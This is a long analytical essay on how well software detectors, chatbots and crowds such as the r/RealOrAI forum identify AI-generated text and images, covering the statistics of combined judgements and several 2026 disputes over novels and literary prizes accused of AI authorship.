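Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that on medium and long texts, Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or AI writing for human. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged no more than about 1% of longer human texts. The open-source detector did far worse, misclassifying up to 78% of human text, according to a 2025 summary from BFI, the University of Chicago institute that published the paper.

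Later tests also found very few false positives for Pangram. The Decoder reports that when the research group Epoch AI tested the same three commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 passages that people had written before ChatGPT, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%). *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts, and neither made a mistake. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain almost no AI text. It flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), and none of 9,687 English documents in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues.

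Across these five tests, Pangram wrongly flagged three of about 35,000 human texts. One of Desai's co-authors works for Pangram, and the team left out texts whose human origin it doubted, but the other four tests give similar results. Pangram seems to have improved, since the versions that Russell and colleagues tried in early 2025 wrongly flagged three or four of 150 articles. But most texts in the recent tests were published prose or web pages, and the error rate could be higher for teenagers' essays or forum posts.

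Two good detectors can disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and ten of the second group AI or mixed. Nobody knows who wrote the articles, but Pangram's low false positive rate suggests that GPTZero missed AI use in many of the 108.

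A detector tested only by its developers warrants more caution. Creo and Ranganath (2026) note in *Show, Don't TELL* that the paper introducing Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector, reported an AUC of 0.99. Three later studies measured 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46, and the last two are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Readers can now also ask a chatbot whether AI wrote a text. The literary magazine *Granta* was mocked in May 2026 for doing this with a disputed story. The mockery would have been fair in 2024, because GPT-4o was right about who wrote the prose only 55% of the time in tests by Desai and colleagues. By late 2026, however, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, as many as Pangram, and falsely flagged only one of the 9,687 human documents.

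Chatbots can also explain their verdicts, though the explanations are sometimes bad. Claude Opus 5.5 occasionally argued that a text must be human because a date in it showed it predated chatbots. When it used this argument about texts with human ideas and AI prose, it judged the prose correctly only 35% of the time, compared with 80% for all such texts.

### What detectors miss

Schnell's essay helps explain why some AI text is so hard to catch. Suppose that human and AI texts are equally common, and that a perfect detector knows exactly how likely each source is to produce any given text. It would always choose the likelier source, but it would be wrong whenever the text had come from the other one. Its average error rate would be:

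smallest possible error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Total variation (TV) measures how different two sources of text are, in this case human writers and AI. It is 0 if they produce every text equally often and 1 if no text could come from both. With a TV of 0.9, even the best possible detector would be wrong 5% of the time. Anything that makes AI text more like human text lowers TV, and better detection software cannot make up for that.

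Short passages contain less evidence of whether AI wrote them. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reports that all three commercial detectors in Jabarian and Imas's study were less accurate on passages of under 50 words. Many product reviews and forum comments are about that long, so detectors are less accurate on some of the texts readers most often wonder about.

Detectors can miss text from models they weren't trained on. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions reduce scientific abstracts to their main points and then write them out again. Pangram 3.3.2 missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model released in 2026. The researchers' own detectors had a similar problem. One trained on Meta's earlier models caught over 99% of the rewrites by the last model before Muse-Glimmer, but only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's.

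Retraining helped, but a single detector trained on all 23 versions still missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 separate detectors together caught nearly every rewrite but falsely flagged about one in eight human-written abstracts.

Pangram withdrew version 3.3.2 at the end of September 2026. *IdeaLens* (2026) tested its successor, Pangram 4, on about 250 stories from each of four 2026 models, and it detected at least 99.2% of each model's stories. The result may be better because the version is newer or because the task is different. A rewritten abstract is short and keeps a human scientist's content, whereas the models invented everything in the stories except the prompt.

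**Mixed texts.** Detector results are less useful when a person and a model have both worked on a text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64–80% of human-written abstracts that a model had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. Those flags correctly indicate AI assistance, but it would be badly misleading to treat them as evidence of AI authorship. Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram on such texts, because it ignores very light editing and their test data labeled any AI-edited text as AI prose. In one dataset, the lightest edits changed only about 2% of the words.

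**Translations and other languages.** *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that, according to Pangram's documentation, version 4.1 isn't meant to judge AI translations. Its makers therefore don't support using it to check a suspicious translated novel. Pangram 4 is also weaker outside English. It caught about 71% of the non-English AI texts in the web study, although that was twice the rate of the open-source detector the researchers were using.

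Automated detection rates fell most when researchers trained a model on a single writer's work. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had chatbots write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. When the chatbots had only instructions and examples, the detector Pangram caught 97% of the passages and another detector, GPTZero, caught 91%. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further (fine-tuned it) on all the works of one author at a time, and detection fell to 3% for Pangram and 0% for GPTZero.

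Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, which a determined amateur could afford. Fine-tuning also seems to remove the cues that people use. Readers with creative writing degrees strongly preferred human writers' passages to those from ordinary chatbots, but they preferred the fine-tuned model's passages to the human ones. Nobody asked them which passages were AI, so this is only indirect evidence about detection. The detectors were also 2025 versions. Still, detection rates also fell sharply in Epoch AI's test once models had samples of an author's writing to imitate.

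### Writers using a second language

Many people believe that detectors are biased against non-native speakers of English, largely because of a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues. As Schnell recounts, they ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. The detectors on average wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91.

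The researchers then asked ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, and the average share flagged as AI-written fell to 11.6%. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had unusually low perplexity, probably because people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and familiar constructions.

Newer tests are more reassuring about bias against non-native writers. Schnell cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on application essays from three admissions cycles before ChatGPT was released, and it flagged almost none. Its false positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test.

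The 61% figure is therefore out of date for the leading detectors, but it may still be a fair warning about any that rely mainly on how predictable the text is. Applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many language learners, so the newer result may not hold for beginners.

### What "98% AI" means

A score of "98% AI" can mean either the probability that AI wrote the text or the share of the text attributed to AI. GPTZero estimates the probability that a document is human, AI or mixed. Pangram divides a text into segments and scores each one, and version 4.1 also reports how much of the text it attributes to AI. A 98% share doesn't measure how likely the detector is to be wrong.

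Even a score meant as a probability depends on an assumed base rate. Schnell imagines a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and falsely flags 5% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, it will correctly flag 95 and falsely flag 495, so only 16% of its flags will be right. If half the essays are AI-generated, 95% of the flags will be right. A company can't build the correct base rate into its score unless it knows where the text came from.

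The best detectors now wrongly flag so little human text that the reliability of a flag depends less on how common AI text is, but the reliability of a clean result still depends on it. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram flagged 0.02% of human abstracts and caught about 20% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. If one abstract in ten were such a rewrite, about 99% of Pangram's flags would be correct, or about 95% if the true false positive rate were at the top of the researchers' margin of error. But about 8% of the abstracts Pangram classified as human would be AI rewrites, only slightly below the 10% among all abstracts.

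## What happens when many judgements are combined

Russell's five experts were more accurate when they voted than individually, because they seldom misjudged the same article. The idea that a group can be much more accurate than its members goes back to Condorcet's 1785 theorem about majority decisions. It is the usual argument for trusting a crowd, but its conditions are hard to meet.

### The jury theorem

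Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, such as "AI" or "human", one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives two conditions for the theorem. Every judge must have the same chance of being right, and it must be above one half. The judges' errors must also be independent, so that knowing that one judge was wrong about an item doesn't change the probability that another was. If both conditions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

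For an odd number of judges n, each right with probability p, the majority's chance of being right is:

P(majority right) = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. If each judge is right 66% of the time, the majority is right about 73% of the time with three judges, 78% with five and 95% with twenty-five. With 101 judges, it is almost never wrong, because the share of correct votes in a large group tends to be close to 66%, which is more than half.

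The same arithmetic makes a majority vote less accurate than a single judge when each judge is right less than half the time. If each is right 45% of the time, a majority vote of twenty-five judges is right about 31% of the time.

A good average can also hide a bias towards one answer. Someone who calls everything AI will be right 66% of the time if 66% of the items are AI, and combining the judgements of a thousand such people will not improve the score. A later version of the theorem therefore requires judges to be right more often than not on AI items and on human items separately.

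### A forum with an answer key

Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, compared this ideal with a real crowd, the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, whose members try to work out whether images, videos and sound clips are real. The results may not apply to text, but few other crowds leave a record that anyone can score.

Members submit "help" posts when they don't know whether an item is AI and want the forum's opinion, and "guess" posts when they know and are testing everyone else. Anyone who calls an item AI has to give a reason. On guess posts, a bot privately asks the submitter for the answer, and nobody may give it away in the comments.

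Twelve hours after a post goes up, the bot publishes a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the comments lean towards AI. On guess posts, it also reveals the submitter's answer, if there is one. Members who comment before then can't see the answer or the score, but they can see what others have written.

Elmas collected posts up to April 2026 and analysed those made after the bot arrived in May 2025. Of 898 guess posts, 329 (37%) had an answer from the submitter, and 285 of these also had enough comments for a score. Counting any score above 0.5 as a verdict of "AI", the results were:

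| | Forum said AI | Forum said real |
|---|---|---|
| 119 AI items | 95 | 24 |
| 166 real items | 55 | 111 |

The forum was right about 206 of the 285 items (72.3%). Calling every item real would have scored 58%, so its members clearly had some skill. They were also too suspicious, making 55 false accusations and 24 misses, which gives a false positive rate of 33.1% and a true positive rate of 79.8%. Accuracy was similar for photos (72%) and videos (75%).

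These figures rely on submitters to say where each item came from. Nobody checked their answers, and some submitters may have been mistaken or lied. Most never answered the bot, and those who did may have been the most confident of their answer. People also choose items for a guessing game because they expect them to fool someone, so the forum might do better on ordinary pictures. On the other hand, its members chose to join a forum about spotting AI and knew that each item was a test.

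The help posts are closer to how suspicion arises elsewhere, but they have no verified answers. Elmas tried to infer the answers from watermarks and original sources that commenters had found, but abandoned the attempt because those same comments would also have influenced the score being tested. The posts where someone found such evidence were also probably the easiest to judge.

### Did pooling the comments help?

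Elmas compared the crowd with its individual members by having language models classify comments that gave both a verdict and an explicit reason. On guess posts with known answers, 594 of these comments clearly chose one side, and 66% of those were right.

The paper describes this 66% as worse than always answering "real", which it says would have scored 69%. That baseline appears to be a mistake, because it comes from a set of 205 posts of which 130, or 63%, were real. It also counts posts, whereas the 66% counts comments, and some posts had many more comments than others. The reported precision and true positive rate imply that about half of the 594 comments were on AI items, so always answering "real" would have been right about half the time. The individual commenters did better than that, but not by much.

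If their errors had been independent, combining the comments should have helped quickly. The results were uneven:

| Reasoned comments on the post | Posts | Majority was right | Independent judges, each right 66% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 65% | 66% |
| 2, both agreeing | 26 | 65% | 79% |
| 3 | 20 | 45% | 73% |
| 4 or more | 27 | 85% | 78% or more |

On the 20 posts with three comments, the majority was wrong about 11, which is worse than a coin toss. In nine of those 11, it called a real item AI. On posts with four or more comments, the majority was right about 23 of 27, or 85%. This may reflect the wisdom of crowds, but with so few posts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 94%.

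Busy posts may also have been easier to judge. Subtracting the other rows from the total gives about 350 comments on the busiest posts, roughly a dozen per post, of which around 70% were right, compared with about 60% on quieter posts. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the posts themselves or from who chose to comment on them.

The bot's score, which is based on the whole thread, was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the majority of reasoned comments, on 157 posts where Elmas could compare the two. But more than half of the posts had only one reasoned comment, so the "majority" was often one person, which makes it hard to tell how much discussion itself improved the verdicts.

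### Growing suspicion

Over the year, the forum became more likely to mistake real pictures for AI. The odds rose by about 16% a month, a trend unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). In three of the later months, the forum was almost evenly divided on real pictures, with average scores between 46% and 51%.

The forum also seems to have caught more of the AI items over time, although that trend was less certain (p = 0.056). The two changes roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy didn't change detectably. That would be expected if members had become readier to accuse without getting better at telling AI images from real ones. More suspicion may be reasonable as AI images spread, but it still means more people are told that their real photographs are fake.

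Elmas can't say what caused the trend. Image generators improved during the year, but the forum's habits may also have changed, and members may have started submitting different kinds of pictures.

### Why the errors are not independent

People can make the same mistakes without speaking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but doesn't make their votes statistically independent, because they may share the same evidence and interpret it the same way. If everyone has heard that strange hands are a sign of AI, a real photograph of an awkwardly bent hand will mislead them all.

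The forum's commenters share a bias toward calling items AI. Their reported results imply that individual comments were right about 78% of the time on AI items but only about 55% on real ones. A majority vote of twenty-five people with these error rates, who were otherwise independent, would be right on nearly every AI item but on only about 69% of real ones. With the forum's mix of items, that comes to about 82% overall, well below the 95% that the simple theorem gives for twenty-five people who are each right 66% of the time.

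Even this assumes that all real items are equally hard. In practice, some real pictures look real to most people, while others look fake to most. Adding judges makes the majority more likely to be right about the first kind and more likely to be wrong about the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic jury theorem for this situation, in which a growing crowd's accuracy approaches the proportion of cases where the judges' shared evidence points the right way, plus half of those where it points neither way.

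Comments that everyone can see create another problem. In a simple example, people comment one after another, each forms a private impression that is right 66% of the time, and AI and real items are equally common. If the first two people both write "AI", the third has good reason to agree even if the picture looks real to them, because two impressions outweigh one. The same is true for everyone after them. Economists call this an information cascade, and it can happen even if nobody in the thread is gullible. In this example, a thread of any length ends up right only 79% of the time, because every comment after the first two that agree adds no information.

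Real commenters are less consistent than this, and some enjoy disagreeing. Elmas didn't measure how much members followed each other's judgements, but suggests doing so by comparing the first comment on each post with later ones.

Many people may also consult the same automated detector. Elmas didn't study this, but a standard model from the jury literature shows what it could do. Each judge copies one shared source with probability π (a number between 0 and 1, not the geometric constant) and otherwise makes up their own mind. If the source is exactly as accurate as the judges, Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that the correlation between any two judges' votes, written ρ, is:

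ρ = π²

A correlation of 0 means two judges' votes are independent, and 1 means they always match. Even a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to judges copying the source about 45% of the time.

Karge also gives a limit on how much copying a crowd can tolerate, which is about 24% for judges who are right 66% of the time. Below that limit, a large enough crowd will outvote the source when it is wrong, but above it the majority will repeat the source's mistakes however many people take part.

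Copying can help someone who can barely tell AI prose from human prose, because they would do better to follow a detector that almost never flags human writing. But when fifty people paste the same page into the same detector, it is a mistake to count their answers as fifty independent judgements, because they all repeat one test result.

Combining detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. In the 2023 experiment with TOEFL essays, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays. If their errors had been independent, at the same average error rate, all seven would have wrongly flagged about three at most.

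### The effective number of judges

Statisticians often summarise this loss by asking how many independent judges would provide as much information as a given group. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. When every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, the usual formula is:

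effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If one vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. A correlation of ρ between votes multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because the errors cancel out less. The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance.

For 1,000 judges with a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.2), or about 5. It is already 3.6 for ten judges and 4.8 for a hundred, so the last 900 add almost nothing. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but can't exceed it.

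Nobody seems to have measured ρ for a crowd looking for hidden AI use, so 0.2 is only an illustration. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides a rough comparison, using a dataset in which 100 people labelled the logical relationship between pairs of sentences. Kohli estimated that ten of these people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The estimate treats the labellers as interchangeable, and judging sentences is a different task from spotting AI. A forum whose members share a list of clues and read each other's comments could easily have a higher correlation.

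AI judges were worse in the same study. Nine models from seven companies were equivalent to only about two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Readers who ask several chatbots whether a text is AI-written may therefore trust a unanimous answer too much.

Choosing more accurate models doesn't necessarily make their errors more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared AI judges that had to pick the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation was 0.21 in the study's main panel, which used five weaker models, each prompted in two ways. Those ten judges counted as 3.5 independent ones. None of these tests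 involved detecting AI text, where the correlations might differ.

The effective number measures how much information a group provides, but Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that groups with the same correlation between each pair of judges can differ greatly in how often their majority is right.

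Two hypothetical crowds show how much a majority's accuracy can depend on the way its members copy a shared source. Both crowds are huge, their members are right 66% of the time, and any two members' votes have a correlation of 0.2. In the first, each person has a 45% chance of copying the source on every item. The majority follows the source, so it is right 66% of the time, no better than a single member. In the second, everyone copies the source on a random fifth of the items and judges independently on the rest, and the majority is right about 93% of the time. A majority of five independent judges with the same individual accuracy would be right 78% of the time, which matches neither crowd.

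### The same forum where AI is rarer

The same skill at spotting AI can produce a much lower share of correct accusations where AI is rarer. On r/RealOrAI, 95 of the 150 items that the forum called AI were AI, a precision of 63%. But 42% of all the items in that test were AI, a much higher share than in many places where people make accusations.

Suppose the same crowd, with the same error rates, judged 1,000 pictures, of which 100 were AI. It would correctly identify about 80 of the AI pictures, but it would also accuse about 298 of the 900 real ones, so only about 21% of its 378 accusations would be correct. If one picture in a hundred were AI, that share would fall to about 2%. Most of the crowd's accusations would be correct only if AI made up more than about 29% of the pictures.

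The forum's verdicts of "real" would be more reliable where AI is rarer. In the test set, 18% of the items that the forum called real were AI. If only one item in ten were AI, this would fall to about 3%. The forum could be useful for ruling out AI use, or for choosing which items to examine more closely, even though most of the people it accused would be innocent.

The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same, but they may not. Members might be less suspicious where they rarely saw AI images. Users could also require more agreement than a score just above 0.5 before accusing anyone, but Elmas reports no error rates for stricter cut-offs.

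### Counting votes and finding evidence

A person who finds the original upload of a disputed photograph adds evidence that can override the majority's judgement. If the photograph was online in 2015, before modern image generators existed, it doesn't matter that forty people thought the shadows looked wrong. People with no skill at recognising AI can check the date themselves, so it can settle the matter for them too.

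Few of the forum's commenters did this kind of checking. Elmas classified 10,745 comments that gave reasons, and 70.5% pointed to something visible or audible, such as a blurred texture or a robotic voice. Only 3.9% described checking a source, for instance with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online. Of the short summaries that the bot began adding to threads in February 2026, 20.6% mentioned such checks.

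Elmas interprets this as the community filtering out weak evidence and keeping the strong. However, some of the increase is expected because a thread has many chances to include a source check. If 3.9% of comments contain one, about 21% of threads with six such comments would have at least one. The two figures also come from somewhat different material. Nearly all the summaries (774 of 821) covered help posts, where members can freely post a source. On a guess post, doing so could break the rule against giving away the answer.

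The summaries still show some sign of filtering. Pooling comments should have made every kind of evidence more common in them, but remarks about visible or audible details stayed at about 69%. Many of these remarks must have been dropped while the source checks were kept. The members may have converged on the better evidence, or the bot may have left the remarks out when choosing what to put in a short summary.

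Source checks tended to clear items of suspicion. Only 31.7% of comments that described a source check concluded that the item was AI, compared with 53.1% of all comments. The figure was also low, at 34.9%, among people who claimed expertise in what the picture showed, such as horse owners commenting on a horse. Elmas doesn't report how often either group was right. But a forum that wrongly suspects a third of real items especially needs evidence that can show an item is genuine.

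Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain why a vote makes poor use of such evidence. If ten people notice the same odd shadow and an eleventh finds the photographer's original file, the vote counts the shadow ten times and the file once, although the file is much stronger evidence. A vote can also miss evidence that is informative only in combination. With the printed Chinese novel, only the stray chatbot sentence and the locked online version together suggested that the sentence got in after the author had uploaded the text.

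Discussion can correct these failures because it lets people adopt each other's evidence before they decide. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's model, discussion usually helps, but it can make the majority less accurate in four situations. In one, some evidence is much easier to share than the rest, and in another, some is much easier to absorb. In a third, everyone starts with different evidence, so partial sharing gives some of it extra weight. In the fourth, people are bad at sharing evidence but good at absorbing what others share. In all four, the group counts widely held evidence even more heavily than it did before discussion.

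Online suspicion is vulnerable to this. "The hands look wrong" takes seconds to type and everyone understands it, while tracing a picture to its source may take an hour and produce a link that few people open. Elmas warns that a false claim to have found the source could also sway an entire thread. But a sceptical reader can check a claimed source by opening the link, comparing the two pictures and seeing whether the date is genuine. Repeating an accusation gives that reader nothing new to check, which is a good reason for Dibia's "corroborated suspicion" to require concrete evidence too.

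## Novels and literary prizes: from reader suspicion to sanction

Unlike the members of r/RealOrAI, who can only give an opinion, publishers can cancel a book and prize juries can strike one from their lists. In 2026 publishers, agents and jurors took such steps several times before anyone had established what part AI had played in the work. The writers in the best-known disputes, Mia Ballard, Jamir Nazir, Thélyson Orélien, Jerry Falade and Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, all deny having used AI to write.

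### *Shy Girl*

In February 2025, Mia Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel about a woman whose captor makes her live as his pet. The Washington Times (2026) reports that early reviews were good and that the book collected thousands of ratings on the book review site Goodreads. Hachette, one of the five largest American publishers, acquired the rights, released the novel in Britain in November 2025 and planned an American edition for spring 2026.

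By then many readers had said the prose looked machine-written. In January 2026 a Reddit thread set out the case against the book, and a long YouTube video took it up. A detector gave the text a score of about 78%. According to Publishers Weekly, readers had been raising concerns for months about the style and a lack of depth. Hachette acted on 19 March, the day after *The New York Times* presented the publisher with evidence of AI use. It cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one, which had sold 1,800 print copies.

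Hachette requires original work and asks authors to disclose AI use. It said it had carried out a thorough review before the cancellation, citing its commitment to "original creative expression and storytelling". That reason does not establish who or what wrote the text.

Ballard told the *Times* that she had not used AI herself, but that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used it without her knowledge. She said she couldn't explain how the acquaintance had used it because she planned to take legal action. She also said the controversy had severely damaged her mental health and reputation.

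If Ballard's account is right, readers correctly detected AI in the text, but those who blamed her for it were wrong. Her statement is weaker evidence than an ordinary admission because it shifts the blame to someone else. Still, both sides accept that AI affected the book, so *Shy Girl* is one of the better examples of readers noticing something that a large publisher had missed or ignored.

Thad McIllroy, a publishing consultant, thinks Hachette ignored the online discussion. He found it hard to believe that nobody there knew of it, because such discussion is the main reason publishers buy self-published books. The readers' complaints seem to have had little effect until a newspaper repeated them. McIllroy also complained that Hachette had given Ballard no chance to defend herself. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, thought the publisher was responding more to its market than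 to a principle. These criticisms hold even if the readers were correct, because a publisher can be right about a text and still treat its author unfairly.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026, "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, won the Caribbean region of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The Free Press reports that the prize narrowed 7,806 entries to 200, then to 25, then to five regional winners. A team of readers assessed the entries first, followed by five judges led by the novelist Louise Doughty. *Granta* published the winning stories.

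On 18 May Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who specialises in innovation and AI, wrote on Bluesky that a "100% AI generated story" appeared to have won. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* reports that similar threads appeared on Reddit and X, and that the people who raised the alarm had run the story through Pangram. Much of the early criticism was about style, especially dashes and sentences of the form "not this, but that". The article counts about 28 dashes in 3,385 words, or roughly one every 120, and asks who decides how many is too many.

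James O'Sullivan, writing about the case on Substack, found several habits typical of current models in the prose, including aphorisms that sound profound but mean little. But he accepted that Nazir might have written the story, since formulaic fiction has won prizes before. Other critics relied on worse evidence. The novelist Kevin Jared Hosein, who won the same regional prize in 2015, said Nazir had admitted that AI had altered his author photograph, and asked why he would stop there. This is weak evidence because many people who would never let a model write for them might use one to improve a portrait.

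Nazir insisted the story was his own and argued that detectors wrongly flag polished human prose. He told the *Observer* that chronic health conditions prevent him from typing at a desk, so he dictates to speech-to-text software and does little editing by keyboard.

*Granta* asked the chatbot Claude, which answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Sigrid Rausing of *Granta* said the judges might have rewarded AI plagiarism and that perhaps nobody would ever know. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, by contrast said on 19 May that it had to operate on a "principle of trust" until there was a reliable way to detect AI that also worked for unpublished fiction. The entrants had declared their work was their own.

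The foundation later examined Nazir's drafts and cleared the story, which then won the overall prize. *Granta* ended its partnership with the competition.

The foundation's finding is the most direct evidence available about how Nazir worked, because the foundation was the only body involved that asked for more than an impression of the finished prose. The story's critics had style cues, a detector result and a chatbot's opinion, all based on the same 3,385 words. Drafts are not conclusive, though, and people who believe the detector will think that the foundation protected its own judges, who had already praised the story in public. It did have an interest in clearing them.

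Screening every entry instead would have been difficult. If a detector wrongly flagged one human story in a thousand, a prize that checked 7,806 entries, nearly all of them human, would accuse about eight innocent writers. It would then need another way to tell them apart from the writers who had used AI.

### Thélyson Orélien and the Goncourt

Thélyson Orélien's *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die") follows a teacher who flees gang violence in Haiti and reaches Canada, as its Haitian-Canadian author did. Boréal published it in Quebec and Grasset in France. By September 2026 it had sold 40,000 copies and won the Prix du Roman Fnac, according to *Du nom que l'on donne aux "affaires"* (Beaufils, 2026). On 2 September the Académie Goncourt named it among 16 candidates for the Prix Goncourt, France's top literary award. The prize pays only about ten euros, but according to *Thélyson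 Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy* (Murua, 2026), winning can add hundreds of thousands of sales.

The accusation came on 21 September from a little-known, anonymous X account called Balance ton Claude, roughly "Denounce Your Claude". Its operators had run more than twenty passages through Pangram, which labelled nearly all of them 100% AI, and they concluded that AI had written almost the whole book. The French essayist Samuel Fitoussi later said he ran the account with others he didn't name.

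The post drew 2.5 million views, helped by an impressive-looking calculation. Casaux (2026), in *IA ou pas ?*, explains that the accusers raised Pangram's advertised false positive rate of 0.0041% to the power of 20 and got about 2 in 10^88, which would make a mistake practically impossible. But Casaux points out that all the passages come from one book, so a quirk of style that causes one false positive can cause one every time. At worst, the twenty results are no stronger evidence than a single result, and the chance of a false flag is about 1 in 24,000.

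That would still be very strong evidence of AI use if the advertised rate held for French literary prose, though it would not show how much a model had written. In *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (2026), Legouge tested Pangram and GPTZero and found that they often detected fully generated texts but gave conflicting results on texts produced by a human using a model.

Orélien denied using AI. He attributed the book's images, repetitions and rhythms to Haitian and Caribbean tradition, and promised a dossier to prove that he had written it (Nwafor, 2026, *I didn't use AI to write my novel*). Grasset called the allegations "atrociously injurious".

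One way to test his explanation is to run the same detector, Pangram, on texts he wrote before 2018, when no chatbot could have produced them. If it flagged those too, his style would be the likely cause; if not, that explanation would look weaker, though his style could have changed since. Linternaute's *Thélyson Orélien accusé d'avoir eu recours à l'IA* (2026) reports that by 23 September someone had put his older writings through Pangram. However, some of the older writing turned out not to be his, which weakens any such comparison.

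That same day the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* reported that a column he had published in 2013 was almost entirely a lightly edited translation of an article from *The Philippine Star*. Radio-Canada found that an early prize-winning story contained phrases from a French book from 1960. Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*, an AFP news agency report, describes both discoveries.

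On 25 September, four days after the first post, the Académie Goncourt removed the novel from its list. It said that "several credible researchers and journalists" had concluded that AI had "in all likelihood very largely" produced the text, and that its role was to honour literature written by humans. AFP noted that nobody had conclusively established AI use and that detection tools gave different results. Glorieux (2026) reports in *Quebec author dropped from Goncourt amid AI, plagiarism allegations* that the academy also cited the plagiarism allegations, so we can't tell whether the jurors would have removed the book over AI alone.

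An author's copying of an article in 2013 is relevant to whether people should believe his assurances, but it is much weaker evidence of how he wrote a particular novel more than a decade later.

Boréal suspended Orélien's promotional tour on the day of the removal but said it stood by his work, and Grasset expressed "absolute trust" in it. In October Orélien sent the media a letter through Grasset. The News International's *Author of bestselling novel denies allegations he used AI for writing* (2026) reports that he again denied using AI, admitted the past plagiarism and called it "unacceptable mistakes". But Boréal confirmed that he had stopped compiling his dossier of evidence, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing software.

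Boréal's position changed on 21 October. La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026) quotes the publisher's statement that new evidence indicated AI had been used in the writing process, although the author had repeatedly assured Boréal that he had never used it for the novel. Boréal said it would not reprint the novel or publish any more of his books.

The new evidence came from an outside analysis that found AI-related markers in the metadata of some of the files, the information a program stores alongside a document, such as when someone created it and with what software. Boréal said it could not establish exactly how Orélien had used AI and that there might never be a definitive answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over* (2026). Legouge (2026), in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*, likewise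 treats the traces as important but insufficient to show what the AI did. In principle, software might leave a marker whether it drafted a chapter or corrected a page of it.

This is better evidence of whether AI played any part than a detector score, because it comes from the working documents and does not depend on style. It also conflicts with what Boréal says Orélien told it. In November the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its spring 2027 edition of the novel, citing undisclosed use of generative AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

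The file traces support the suspicion that AI had some role in the novel, which two publishers, several prize juries and buyers in more than 20 countries had accepted. However, Boréal has not established the anonymous account's claim that AI wrote nearly all of it.

The traces also don't justify what the Goncourt did, since the jurors acted 26 days before Boréal announced the traces. Two days after the removal, Beaufils objected that large news outlets had rushed to analyse a claim that came from an unknown account and relied on one piece of software. Much of what the academy cited as the view of researchers and journalists had followed from that claim, so those opinions were hardly independent.

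### Agents who withdrew their own clients' books

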